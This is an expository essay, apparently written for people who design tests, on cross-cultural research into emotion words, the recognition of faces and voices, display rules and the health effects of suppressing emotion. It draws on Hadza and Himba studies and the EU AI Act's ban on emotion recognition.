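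A score of 1 means the clusters are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. The average for emotions was 0.09 across the 190 possible pairings of families. The same method gave 0.35 for colours. Networks with few links can have misleadingly low scores, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only the pairings that were more alike than chance would predict, which left 57 for emotions. The averages rose to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours.

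Emotion vocabularies seem to vary a good deal, and more than colour vocabularies do. Anger, for instance, was linked with envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, but with hate, badness and pride in the Austronesian languages, which include Tagalog and Malay. The comparison with colour vocabularies matters because poor dictionaries would presumably lower the scores for both.

Language families that were geographically closer had more similar clusters of emotion concepts, as one would expect if peoples borrow these concepts from their neighbours or inherit them from common ancestors. However, the correlation between distance and similarity was weak (−0.26), so distance accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in similarity.

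Jackson and colleagues also found similarities across language families. Two hundred online participants rated the 24 concepts for valence, arousal and four other qualities, such as dominance and certainty. The researchers used these ratings to predict which concepts would fall into the same cluster, then left out one quality at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. Valence mattered most in 13 of the 19 families that they could analyse, and arousal in the other six. The other four qualities had much less influence.

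This result suggests that languages everywhere tend to have separate words for pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and for activated and calm ones. But the researchers applied one set of ratings to every language family, which assumes, for example, that pity is equally unpleasant for everyone. Some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love, so their speakers may find pity more pleasant, or love sadder, than the raters did.

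Two scholars outside the project raised further doubts in Scientific American's *Emotional Words Such as "Love" Mean Different Things in Different Languages*. The psychologist Asifa Majid noted that linguists who compile word lists in the field may get only approximate translations of emotion words. The linguist William Croft said that some of the language families include many languages spread over a wide area, so the cultural causes of the differences need closer study. The method also can't discover concepts like *fago*, because it starts with a fixed list of 24 concepts and looks for words that express them.

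### From words to concepts

Majid also asked whether the variation is only in language or reflects how people experience emotions. People who use one word for two things don't necessarily think of them as the same. English speakers call both a good joke and a strange noise from the car "funny" without confusing the two. Similarly, Persian speakers may have one word for grief and regret and still know whether they are mourning a father or wishing they had visited him.

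People can also recognise a feeling they can't name. The anthropologist Alan Fiske and his colleagues study what English speakers sometimes call being moved. It arises when people suddenly become closer, for example at a reunion, and may bring tears, goosebumps or a warm feeling in the chest. *The Lexical Fallacy in Emotion Research* (Fiske, 2019) uses the Sanskrit name *kama muta* for the feeling because no everyday word fitted it exactly. Americans, Germans, Norwegians and French people seem to feel it when they see a cute baby but have no name for it in that setting, while Hungarian, Estonian and Finnish speakers have one.

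Fiske reports that research with more than 10,000 people in 15 languages found that the signs of *kama muta* tend to occur together. He acknowledges that his group can't yet say how many of these signs an episode must have to count as *kama muta*. If he is roughly right, a language's emotion words don't cover everything its speakers feel and notice.

Liu and Giner-Sorolla describe an experiment in which Americans read nine scenarios based on five Chinese forms of shame. The Americans could tell the five forms apart, although English has no separate words for them. But the experimenters hadn't checked with Chinese speakers that the scenarios matched the five forms, so the Americans may have distinguished the stories without grasping the Chinese concepts.

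Emotion words often translate well. Liu and Giner-Sorolla cite a study of 34 national samples in which people distinguished shame from guilt in very similar ways. Wong and Yeung, in *Exploring the meaning of pride and shame in Hong Kong-Chinese*, found broadly similar features for both emotions in Hong Kong and American usage. For shame, the differences they found were in bodily symptoms and how the emotion feels.

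The best reply is that a paraphrase gives the meaning of an emotion word but not its everyday use. According to the British Psychological Society, the psychologist Tim Lomas, who collects untranslatable words for positive feelings, argues that a feeling people can't identify remains "just another unconceptualised ripple". Parkinson (2023) holds that emotion words not only name existing states but also shape how people see their own and each other's emotions. A child who grows up with *fago* hears adults apply the word to some people and not to others, and learns what they expect of someone who feels it. A visitor with a good definition has none of that practice, and may recognise a younger brother's illness as an occasion for *fago* but hesitate over a rude cousin who has lost his canoe.

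The reply shows that knowing a concept's definition is not the same as being competent with it. This doesn't rule out outsiders acquiring that competence, since newcomers can practise. The reply also weakens the evidence from word counts. If competence depends on use, a list of 113 entries doesn't prove that people use 113 concepts, and Chinese participants' loose use of the eight common terms suggests that they don't need such fine distinctions for every purpose.

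### How much of the premise survives

Emotion concepts do differ between languages, but how much they differ depends on how detailed the question is. Most languages distinguish pleasant from unpleasant emotions, so a test author can ask almost anywhere whether a feeling is pleasant. People may still disagree about the answer, as they did over the greeting kisses. Jackson and colleagues studied how languages group emotions, not how people feel about particular events, so their findings don't rule out such disagreement.

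Questions about broad kinds of emotion, such as shame, guilt and anger, can usually be translated accurately if the test writer checks each pair of words, since a dictionary would have paired *can kui* with the wrong word. Local knowledge is essential for questions about which of several similar words fits best, what typically causes an emotion, or what a person feeling it will do. These differences don't prove that people in different places have different underlying emotions. Gervais (2024) suggests that populations may draw in different ways on networks of attitudes and emotions that all humans share.

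Questions about emotion that have the same answer across languages are also the easiest. Nearly every adult knows that grief is unpleasant and that an insult can make people angry, so a test limited to such questions could not tell perceptive people from average ones. To do that, it would need questions about finer distinctions, which vary most between languages and communities.

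## Recognising emotion in faces and voices, and how the test format shapes the result

A test author might use faces and voices to avoid differences in vocabulary. If frightened people everywhere gasp with wide eyes, and observers everywhere recognise this as fear, then a photograph of that expression has one right answer for every test-taker. Basic emotion theory predicts such universal signals. Researchers have been testing the idea since Darwin's time and still disagree, largely because participants agree much more on which emotion is being expressed when they choose from a few answers than when they give their own.

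### Naming an expression or choosing one

In free labelling, people describe an expression in their own words. In choice-from-array, they match an expression to one of a few words, stories or pictures that the researcher supplies.

When Darwin let people label photographs freely, their answers were quite varied, according to Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020) in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*. But the questions he sent to missionaries and other travellers already contained the emotion word. In one, he asked whether shame makes people blush, and how far down the body.

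Choice-from-array suits fieldwork because people don't need to read, and a short story can convey a feeling that is hard to translate with a single word. But people can pick the expected answer without recognising the emotion. Suppose a man hears that a woman's child has died and that she feels very sad, and must choose between a photograph of a frown and one of a smile. He can get it right knowing only that the event is unpleasant and that smiles are pleasant. With more options, he can rule out the faces he has already matched to other stories and pick the one that remains.

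Test-takers may also choose the closest option when none matches what they would have said. *Context Facilitates Performance on a Classic Cross-Cultural Emotion Perception Task* (Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which people called scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled" after hearing stories about those feelings. If they had heard only stories about anger, they would probably have matched the scowls to anger, which would have looked like agreement that scowls mean anger. Repetition can also teach people the expected pairing. In another experiment, children learned to call a made-up puffed-out face "pax" by doing a task of this kind.

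Free labelling has the opposite weakness. It tests people's vocabulary and willingness to talk about feelings as well as their perception, so people who see the same thing in a face may appear to disagree.

### Ekman's early studies

The psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues produced the classic evidence for universal expressions around 1970, in small communities that included the Fore of Papua New Guinea. They typically told each person a short story about an emotional event and asked them to choose the matching face from two or three photographs. People chose the expected face more often than they would have by guessing. The researchers concluded that humans everywhere recognise expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

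Ekman had reasons for using this format. He later wrote that when he asked the Fore to make up stories about photographs of faces, "It was like pulling teeth." He wondered whether the translation was at fault or whether the Fore just didn't make up stories about strangers. Hundreds of later studies using choice-from-array in countries including Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India and Turkey also support universality. But people in those countries have often seen Western films and advertisements, so studies of more isolated communities carry more weight.

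Gendron and colleagues think that even the studies of isolated communities may overstate how universally people recognise emotions. The researchers who ran those studies didn't check whether participants could succeed just by telling pleasant faces from unpleasant ones, and one of the communities, the Fore, had been in regular contact with Western settlers and missionaries.

### The Hadza and six American faces

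To address these problems, Gendron and colleagues used both formats with the Hadza, the Tanzanian hunter-gatherers who also gave the interviews about emotional events. Many evolutionary psychologists think facial expressions evolved to solve problems that small groups of hunter-gatherers faced in Africa. The Hadza are a modern people, but they live in small groups and get most of their food from the wild, in a landscape like that of early humans. Most participants had never been to school.

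In the free-labelling study, 43 Hadza and 45 American adults looked at six posed photographs and said what the person in each was feeling. The faces were a scowl for anger, a wrinkled nose for disgust, a wide-eyed gasp for fear, a smile for happiness, a pout for sadness and a wide-eyed face for surprise. Hadza participants could answer in Hadzane, their own language, or in Swahili. On average, Americans gave the expected emotion word or a synonym 73 per cent of the time, and Hadza participants 24 per cent. Hadza participants who spoke little Swahili and had no schooling scored about the same as the Hadza group as a whole, at 25 per cent.

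The average combines very different results for the six faces. About two thirds of Hadza participants called the scowl angry, nearly the same proportion as in the United States, and 44 per cent called the smile happy. No more than 15 per cent gave the expected word for any of the other four faces. The result for the scowl is less informative than it seems, because Hadza participants also used "angry" more than any of the other five expected words for the pout, the gasp and the wrinkled nose.

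Some of the gap may come from vocabulary. Gendron and colleagues counted only 21 clear terms for mental states in a dictionary of Hadzane, and they had to borrow Swahili words for "sadness" and "surprise" in their next study. The choice of photographs also favoured the Americans, because the researchers used only faces in which at least 75 per cent of a separate American sample saw the intended emotion. The results show how far Hadza participants shared American ideas about six facial expressions, but not how well Hadza people recognise emotion in one another.

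In the choice-from-array study, 48 Hadza and 48 American adults heard short stories that each named an emotion, and chose between two faces for each story. For a story about anger, the expected face was a scowl, and the wrong face could be a smile, which is pleasant, or a gasp, which is as unpleasant and activated as a scowl. Someone who could judge only valence (how pleasant a face is) and arousal (how activated it is) would have to guess between the scowl and the gasp. The table shows the estimated probability of choosing the expected face, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

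| How the two faces differed | Hadza | United States |
|---|---|---|
| In valence and arousal | 80% | 90% |
| In valence only | 77% | 87% |
| In arousal only | 62% | 83% |
| In neither | 64% | 87% |

Hadza participants did much better when they could use valence. Without it they still beat chance, but a score of 64 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. A standard correction for guessing, where *k* is the number of options, is:

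corrected score = (proportion correct − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*)

Correcting for guessing between two options lowers 64 per cent to 28 per cent, and the American 87 per cent to 74 per cent. These figures are close to the free-labelling averages of 24 and 73 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the trials without valence or arousal clues covered only anger, fear and disgust. But it suggests that most of the extra agreement in the choice-from-array study came from guessing and from telling pleasant faces from unpleasant ones.

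Hadza participants did best on fear in those trials. They chose the gasping face for fear 72 per cent of the time, although only 7 per cent had called it fear when they labelled it freely. They may have recognised fear without thinking to name it, or they may have reasoned that someone in danger opens their eyes wide to see what is coming, which they could do without associating a particular expression with fear. Participants who had been to school chose the gasping face more often.

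Gendron and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza. A basic emotion theorist could reply that weaker versions of universality predict only that people will beat chance, which the Hadza did. But a test isn't neutral just because both groups beat chance. If Americans get a question right 87 per cent of the time and Hadza people 64 per cent, the question is fair only if the Hadza really are worse at perceiving emotion, which neither side believes.

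### Is "crying" a wrong answer?

When researchers asked what the person in a photograph was feeling, Hadza participants often described what the person was doing. On average, 49 per cent of Hadza answers described an action, compared with 6 per cent of American ones. Forty-two per cent of Hadza participants said that the pouting person was crying, and 58 per cent said that the smiling person was smiling or laughing. A strict marker would give "crying" no credit because it doesn't name a feeling.

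That seems harsh, because "crying" is a sensible reading of a pout. The answer also goes beyond the photograph, since a still picture can't show someone sobbing. A woman who sees her neighbour crying knows most of what she needs to know to help him, whether or not she calls him sad. In some societies, people avoid stating what is in another person's mind and may say that nobody can know it. For them, "crying" could be the proper answer to a question about feelings.

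If a more generous marker accepted actions that fit the expected emotion, the Hadza score for the pout would rise from 12 per cent to as much as 54 per cent, and the score for the smile from 44 per cent to at least 58 per cent. Much of the apparent disagreement about these two faces may therefore be about what kind of answer the question calls for. Scores for the gasp and the wrinkled nose would rise little, because participants described those faces in many different ways. The marker would also be accepting some answers that weren't specific to one face, since 17 per cent of participants said that the person with the wrinkled nose was crying.

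An experiment with the Himba, a herding people in northwestern Namibia, suggests that the answer format isn't the whole explanation. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations*, played laughs, screams, sighs and other wordless sounds recorded by English speakers to 24 Himba and 24 American listeners. If a listener named an action, such as "screaming", the researchers asked for a word for the feeling. With this prompting, Himba listeners mentioned a mental state on 71 per cent of trials, not far below the American 83 per cent. But laughter was the only sound they labelled as expected more often than chance would predict. They used "fear" for screams, but also for many other sounds. For the remaining seven emotions, including anger, sadness and relief, fewer than 5 per cent of their labels were the expected ones.

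### The dispute over the Himba

Sauter, Eisner, Ekman and colleagues had already reached a different conclusion about the Himba in *Universal vocal signals of emotion* (2009). They tested 29 Himba and 25 British listeners with wordless sounds for nine emotions. Each listener heard a story, said how the person in it was feeling, and then chose which of two sounds that person would make. For each emotion, the wrong sound had the same valence as the right one in two trials and the opposite valence in two others.

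Himba listeners beat chance for amusement, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and surprise, but not for achievement, relief or sensual pleasure. The researchers suggest that many positive signals serve to build bonds within a group, so groups may have less reason to share them with outsiders. *Cross-cultural recognition of basic emotions through nonverbal emotional vocalizations* (2010), by the same team, reported that Western listeners also recognised Himba sounds for the basic emotions. That makes it harder to explain the results by Himba exposure to Western habits. Himba accuracy was modest, however, at 62.5 per cent compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, according to *Novel vocalizations are understood across cultures*.

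Gendron and colleagues then ran a choice-from-array study with 37 Himba listeners, using the stories from the earlier research. The listeners beat chance only when the two sounds differed in valence but not in arousal, and then they were right just 61 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that Himba listeners could tell whether a sound was pleasant or unpleasant, but not which emotion it expressed.

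Listeners did no better than chance when the sounds differed in both valence and arousal, which doesn't fit this explanation because valence should have helped them there too. Gendron and colleagues suggest that the difference in arousal may have distracted listeners. The experiment may also have been too small to detect modest recognition, since each listener completed only four or five trials of each type. *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition* also raises a doubt about the free-labelling study, because the Himba and American listeners differed in schooling, income and language as well as in their cultures' ideas about emotion.

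Sauter and colleagues replied in *Emotional vocalizations are recognized across cultures regardless of the valence of distractors* (2015). They reanalysed their original data and reported that Himba listeners had recognised the sounds whether or not the wrong sound had the same valence as the right one. They attributed the different results partly to the positive emotions in the later study, such as triumph and relief, which they hadn't expected Himba listeners to recognise. They also said that the later study didn't properly check that listeners had understood each story. In their own study, listeners could replay a story until they could explain the emotion in their own words, and only then heard the sounds.

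Gendron, Roberson and Barrett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in Emotion Perception Is Real*, replied that leaving out the positive emotions didn't change their results. They also argued that the check could have taught Himba listeners Western emotion categories, because listeners couldn't continue until the experimenter accepted their explanation of the story. In *Additional aspects of the Sauter et. al (2010) experiment*, notes to a book on her theory, Barrett says that the original publication didn't report this step. That is unfair, because both the 2009 and 2010 papers mention that the researchers asked how the person in the story felt. The researchers first reported how strictly they had applied the check in 2015.

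The criticism of the check has some merit, but it can't easily explain the whole result. A listener who understands that a man in a story is afraid still has to work out which sound goes with fear. Repetition might have helped, because the researchers played all the pairs for one emotion together, and every pair included the right kind of sound. But Himba listeners went through the same procedure for relief, achievement and sensual pleasure, and didn't learn to choose those sounds. The early results therefore probably reflect some real recognition, though at 62.5 per cent it was weak.

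### Unfamiliar emotions with made-up sounds

Hoemann and colleagues tested how much agreement the procedure could produce without any established signal. They chose six emotion concepts that have no single word in English, Mandarin or Hadzane, including *gigil*, a Filipino word for the urge to squeeze something very cute, and *itoshii*, which they describe as a Japanese word for bittersweet longing for an absent loved one. They invented a sound for each concept and had actors perform it. Before the main task, some or all of the participants in each country labelled the sounds in their own words and agreed very little.

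The main task copied the design of Sauter and colleagues, including the check on understanding and the grouping of trials by emotion. On each trial, participants heard a story, such as one about a person who sees a chubby baby and wants to squeeze it, and then chose between two of the invented sounds. The 55 Hadza participants scored above chance for three of the six emotions, the 34 Chinese participants for four, and the 42 Americans for all six. Researchers would have taken these results as evidence of universality if the emotions had been anger or fear.

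The check on understanding also removed some disagreement. The researchers treated *lajja*, an Indian concept of respectful or playful shame, as pleasant because it is pleasant in the community it comes from. In the story, someone makes a small mistake that others will notice, feels bad and acts playful. Every Chinese participant described the feeling as unpleasant, so the researchers dropped all the Chinese data for *lajja*. A reader unfamiliar with the concept might well think the Chinese participants had understood the story.

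The results also have a more universalist interpretation. *Novel vocalizations are understood across cultures* reports that people can often guess what a stranger from a distant culture means by a newly invented sound, because the sound resembles its meaning in some way. The actors in Hoemann and colleagues' study imagined the emotional situations while they performed, so they may have put some tenderness into the *gigil* sound and some longing into the *itoshii* one. Participants who matched these sounds to the stories would then have understood emotion that was really expressed in the sounds, even if they couldn't have named it beforehand.

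This would mean that the choice-from-array format doesn't create agreement on its own. But agreement would still be weaker evidence of evolved signals, because people can apparently match a sound to a feeling when no such signal exists. The study also can't show whether the stories, the repetition or the check on understanding helped most, since every participant had all three.

### Better than chance, and better still with one's own group

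The evidence for universality extends beyond a few isolated communities. *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002) combined many earlier studies and found that people recognise emotions from other cultures better than chance. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein) found the same in 37 studies of the voice, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44.

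Most studies of this kind offered people a set of answers, so they are open to the objections about elimination and valence. Some researchers have dealt with valence. For *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations*, actors from India, Kenya, Singapore and the United States made sounds for nine positive and nine negative emotions. Swedish listeners then chose only among emotions of the same valence, so telling pleasant from unpleasant couldn't help them. They still beat chance for basic emotions such as anger and fear, and for positive ones such as interest and relief, but their accuracy was only modest for affection, guilt, pride and shame. However, differences in arousal may have helped them, and they have probably heard many foreign voices in films.

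Both meta-analyses also found an in-group advantage, with people recognising emotions more accurately in members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. Elfenbein and Ambady found that the advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, measured by whether they lived in the same country, how near they were and how much they telephoned each other. Minorities also judged the majority's emotions more accurately than the majority judged theirs, perhaps because minorities see more of the majority than the other way round.

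One explanation is that emotional expressions have dialects. According to *Vocal communication across cultures*, groups whose members mostly interact with one another develop small differences in style, which make their expressions harder for outsiders to read. These differences presumably have limits, since no community is likely to use a frown as a smile. It's unclear how far the advantage extends to everyday life. Cong, Yurdum and colleagues point out in *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* that the evidence on faces comes mainly from posed expressions, and people may pose in a more local style than they use spontaneously.

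The in-group advantage is a problem for neutral testing even if basic emotion theory is correct. Suppose two women, one in Nairobi and one in Boston, are equally good at reading faces, and both take a test made from photographs of Bostonians. The woman in Boston will probably score higher because the faces are more familiar to her. The test could include equal numbers of faces from both cities, which would be fair to these two women but not to a third in Jakarta.

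### Expressions in online video

Most of this research examines how people interpret facial expressions, which doesn't show when people make them. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen et al., 2021) used machine learning to look for 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million online videos from 144 countries. It also classified what was happening in the videos, such as a wedding or a sporting contest, and calculated which expressions tended to appear in which settings. These associations were about 70 per cent the same across 12 regions of the world.

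This is good evidence that people in connected societies make similar faces on similar occasions, and it doesn't rely on posed photographs or a choice between two pictures. But the researchers trained their system on labels from English-speaking raters in India, so it sorted faces from around the world into categories those raters recognised. People also choose what to film and upload, and communities like the Hadza hardly appear online. Above all, similar faces in similar settings don't show that people feel the same thing. People may smile at weddings everywhere because they are happy, because guests are expected to look happy, or because they are being filmed.

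The most useful findings for a test author are that people everywhere seem able to tell many pleasant expressions from unpleasant ones, and that laughter is recognised especially well across cultures. Himba listeners labelled it as amusement or happiness 79 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for Americans. As with emotion concepts, though, the questions that work in every culture are also the easiest.

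### The law on machines that read emotions

The European Union took this uncertainty into account when it regulated software that infers people's emotions. Recital 44 of its AI Act says that expressions of emotion "vary considerably across cultures and situations", and even within one person. It lists the technology's shortcomings as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Reliability and specificity are separate problems. Most Hadza participants called the scowl angry, which is fairly reliable, but many also called other faces angry, so the label wasn't specific to scowls.

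Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical and safety purposes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, and that emotion recognition outside the ban counts as high-risk, a category with stricter rules. The ban doesn't seem to cover systems that infer a person's intentions. As an example of workplace emotion recognition, Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) describes interview software that judges candidates' enthusiasm, confidence or stress from their faces and voices.

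Besides cultural variation, Recital 44 cites the intrusiveness of these systems and the power that employers and schools have over people as reasons for the ban, so better science wouldn't remove every objection. The ban doesn't apply to software that analyses only the wording of a message, because typed words aren't biometric data.

The ban covers using software to infer what people feel, but not testing how well people recognise emotions in others. An employer in the EU may not use software to decide from a candidate's face that she is anxious, but may still show her photographs of faces, ask which one is anxious, and mark her answer against a scoring key from another country.

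## Expression norms and the value of indirect expression

A face can also mislead an observer because the person is following a rule about what to show. Such rules affect test questions that ask how a person should express a feeling. They also affect questions that ask what a quiet person feels, because nobody can answer those well without knowing how much people in that setting usually show.

### Rules about what to show

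Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced the idea of display rules in 1969. Matsumoto and Wilson (2022), in *A Half-Century Assessment of the Study of Culture and Emotion*, report that children know and follow such rules by age six. For example, people may exaggerate sadness at a funeral and play it down at a wedding, and service workers stay pleasant whatever they feel (Maricopa Community Colleges, *Cultural Display Rules*).

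A display rule is different from both a feeling and an emotion concept. Suppose a man attends the wedding of a woman he still loves. He feels sad, and he recognises the feeling because his concept of sadness includes losses like this one. He smiles for the photographs because wedding guests are supposed to smile. An observer who knows this rule won't take the smile as proof that he is happy, but a visitor might if guests smile only when they feel like smiling where the visitor comes from. So even a question about what the man feels, which looks like a test of perception, partly tests knowledge of the local rule.

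In an experiment that Friesen reported in 1972, American and Japanese participants watched films of mutilated bodies and sinus surgery. When they watched alone, both groups showed disgust, fear, sadness and anger in similar ways. Their expressions were less alike in a later session with an experimenter in the room. Researchers explained this with the idea of display rules, concluding that the two groups had different rules for showing such feelings in company. But company may also have changed what people felt, and researchers can't tell the two effects apart from recordings of faces.

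*Development and Validation of a Measure of Display Rule Knowledge* (Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues, 2005) describes a questionnaire that offers five ways of responding to an emotion. A woman whose friend gives her an ugly vase, for example, can express her disappointment as she feels it, deamplify it by showing less, amplify it by showing more, qualify it by adding a smile to soften it, or mask it by acting delighted.

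### Surveys of expression and suppression

Most early research on display rules compared only a few countries. David Matsumoto and his colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 people in 32 countries for *Mapping expressive differences around the world* (2008). In general, people approved of showing more emotion to their in-group, such as family and close friends, than to outsiders, and they thought that everyone should control their expressions to some extent. People in individualistic countries, which give more weight to personal goals, approved of more expression overall than people in collectivistic ones. People in the two kinds of country also differed on which emotions were suitable to show to their in-group and to outsiders.

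A second survey by Matsumoto and colleagues, *Culture, emotion regulation, and adjustment*, compared two ways of managing emotion in 23 countries. Suppression means keeping a feeling from showing, and reappraisal means changing how one thinks about a situation to feel differently. People suppressed more in countries that valued hierarchy and social order than in countries that valued equality and emotional independence. Those who reappraised more also tended to suppress more in the first group of countries, but less in the second.

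Studies comparing East Asians with Westerners give less consistent results. *Exploring Cultural Influences in the Associations Between Emotion Regulation and Mental Health* (Qiu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 studies, thirteen of which compared how often the two groups suppress their emotions. Eight found no significant difference, two found more suppression among East Asians, and two found that Koreans expressed their emotions more than Americans did. In the remaining study, Japanese participants were more likely to hide pleasant feelings out of concern for others, while Western participants were more likely to hide unpleasant ones.

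The two sets of findings can both be right, because 23 countries differ in more ways than East Asia and the West do. But both rely largely on questionnaires, and people may judge themselves by local standards. A man in Seoul who says that he often shows his feelings may mean often for someone in Seoul. Only 40 per cent of the studies in the review checked for measurement invariance, the statistical condition that people with the same level of a trait get the same expected score whatever group they belong to. Without this check, average scores may hide a real difference between groups or suggest a false one.

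### The feelings people want to have

A person who looks calm may not be hiding anything. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes ideal affect, the feelings people would like to have, from the feelings they actually have. In *The Cultural Shaping of Emotion* (2013), she treats ideal affect as one of several aspects of emotional life that culture can shape separately.

Shao and colleagues summarise a 2006 comparison by Tsai, Knutson and Fung, in which European Americans and Asian Americans wanted excited kinds of happiness more than Hong Kong Chinese participants did. Hong Kong Chinese and Asian American participants wanted calm kinds more than European Americans did. Culture had more influence on the feelings people wanted than on the feelings they reported having. One possible reason is that visible excitement can make others jealous, which matters more where people highly value harmony.

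Ideal affect can influence who gets a job. *Self- and Other-Orientation in High Rank* describes a study in which imaginary job applicants who showed excitement were more likely to be hired in the United States than in China. An American interviewer might think a calm candidate from Hong Kong is hiding a lack of interest, when she is showing the state of mind she considers best for work. He would be wrong about her feelings even if he knew how much people in Hong Kong usually hide, because he misunderstands what she wants to feel.

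### What holding back costs

Psychologists in Western countries have often treated suppression as unhealthy. *Associations Between Emotion Regulation and Life Satisfaction Among University Students* opens with a German proverb that a sorrow shared is a sorrow halved and a Japanese one about a smiling face and a crying heart. Western studies had linked suppression to low well-being, but the paper cites earlier studies that found no such link in Hong Kong, Japan or Singapore.

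Suppression can also affect the listener. In *The social consequences of expressive suppression*, Butler, Egloff and colleagues (2003) asked pairs of women who were strangers to discuss an upsetting topic. One woman in each pair hid her emotions, responded naturally, or tried to think about the topic in a way that would upset her less. Only hiding emotions disrupted the conversation, and it also increased the other woman's blood pressure response.

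In *Emotion regulation and culture*, Butler, Lee and Gross (2007) then asked whether this effect depends on cultural values. Women in the United States rated their values on a scale from purely European to a mixture of European and Asian. The women talked in pairs, some with instructions to hide their emotions. Suppressors with European values became less responsive and more hostile, and their partners viewed them more negatively. These effects were weaker when the suppressor also held Asian values.

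Graphs in Penn State's textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation* show the size of the difference. Women told to suppress their emotions looked unresponsive about 15 per cent of the time if they held European values, and about 11 per cent if they held both European and Asian values. Women who weren't given this instruction looked unresponsive about 2 per cent of the time. On this measure, the effect of suppression was roughly a third smaller for women who also held Asian values.

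The 2007 experiment suggests how suppression can do less harm. Women with Asian values remained more responsive to their partners while hiding their feelings, and this accounted for the weaker effects. They also suppressed more in daily life, so they may have had more practice at paying attention to someone while showing little emotion. However, the researchers couldn't assign values at random, so the women with Asian values may have differed from the rest in other ways.

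The physical effects of expressing emotion may also differ across cultural groups. Butler, Lee and Gross (2009), in *Does expressing your emotions raise or lower your blood pressure?*, recorded women's blood pressure as they talked about a distressing film with a partner of the same ethnicity. In European American pairs, women who expressed more emotion had lower blood pressure. Asian American pairs showed a trend in the opposite direction.

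The strongest evidence against a cultural difference comes from Roberts, Levenson and Gross (2008), in *Cardiovascular costs of emotion suppression cross ethnic lines*. They showed a disgusting film to 168 African American, Chinese American, European American and Mexican American participants and told half of them to hide their emotions. Hiding emotions increased cardiovascular activity without changing how people felt, and the effect didn't differ between the four groups. The results may differ from those of the other experiments because these participants watched a film, while the women in the other experiments were talking to somebody. Keeping a straight face may take the same physical effort everywhere, while its effect on a conversation depends on what the other person expects.

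Qiu and colleagues found a similar mixture in research on mental health. Of eighteen studies on suppression, seven linked it to poorer mental health in both East Asians and Westerners. Eight found the link in Westerners but a much weaker link, or none, in East Asians. Findings on anger don't consistently fit this pattern. *Cultural Differences in Emotion Suppression in Belgian and Japanese Couples* cites a study in which suppressed anger had a weaker link with depression in people who saw themselves as closely connected to others. But Qiu and colleagues describe a study in which suppressing anger was linked to lower life satisfaction, more strongly in Japanese participants than in Americans (correlations of 0.47 and 0.33 in size).

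Most of these studies measured suppression and mental health at the same time, so hiding feelings may cause unhappiness, or unhappiness may lead people to hide their feelings. *The Regulation of Induced Depression during a Frustrating Situation* reports an experiment that avoids this problem. Chinese participants did a frustrating task, and those who hid their emotions had no significant rise in depressed feelings. But the experiment had no comparison group from another culture, so it can't show that the result was due to the participants being Chinese.

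### Expressed anger and health in Japan and the United States

The largest of these studies, *Expression of Anger and Ill Health in Two Cultures* (Kitayama, Park and colleagues, 2015), compared 1,054 Americans with 382 people from the Tokyo area. Participants rated how often they expressed anger aggressively, for example by slamming doors or saying nasty things. The researchers combined two blood markers of inflammation, blood pressure and a cholesterol ratio into a single health risk score for each person.

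Americans who expressed more anger had higher health risk, as earlier Western research would predict, but Japanese participants who did so had lower risk. After allowing for age, sex, weight distribution, smoking, drinking, social status and other factors, the researchers estimated that each extra point on the anger scale was associated with a 0.02 rise in the risk score for Americans and a 0.03 fall for Japanese participants.

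These effects are small. The anger scores in each country had a standard deviation of about three points, so a person who scored one standard deviation above the average would differ in risk by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The difference between the two countries explained 0.6 per cent of the variation in risk, compared with 41 per cent for all the other factors together. The researchers also measured anger and health only once, so they can't conclude that shouting protects the heart.

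Kitayama and colleagues attribute the result to differences in who expresses anger. Americans express anger mainly when something has frustrated them, so expressing it often may be a sign of a difficult life. In Japan, norms discourage people from showing anger but make an exception for the powerful, so expressing it often may be a sign of privilege. Park and Kitayama (2018) call these the vented frustration and dominance display hypotheses in *Anger Expression and Health*.

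In support of this explanation, an earlier study found that high-status Japanese people expressed more anger than low-status ones, while Americans showed the opposite pattern. But if anger is linked to good health because it reflects privilege, controlling for social status should have weakened the link, and the link remained. The researchers reply that there are other sources of power, such as having meek subordinates. *Self- and Other-Orientation in High Rank* raises another difficulty, because it reports that Japanese people are less likely than Americans to agree that power lets a person display any emotion.

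Japanese participants who held anger in also had slightly lower risk, but so did those who let it out, and people who did more of one tended to do more of the other. The study therefore doesn't show that holding anger in is healthy in Japan. It also doesn't show that the Japanese concept of anger is gentler. Lindquist connects the findings to a Japanese wish to mend relationships, but slamming doors is unlikely to mend them. The results are better evidence about who may show anger than about how people in Japan understand it.

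A later comparison gives weak support to the idea that suppression has different effects in Japan and the United States. Watanabe, Kitayama and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion suppression differentially moderates the link between stress and cardiovascular disease risk*, studied 315 Japanese and 524 American adults. Americans under more stress had higher cardiovascular risk whether or not they suppressed their emotions. Among Japanese participants who suppressed a lot, those under more stress had slightly lower risk, but the correlation was only −0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.05, so there may be no link.

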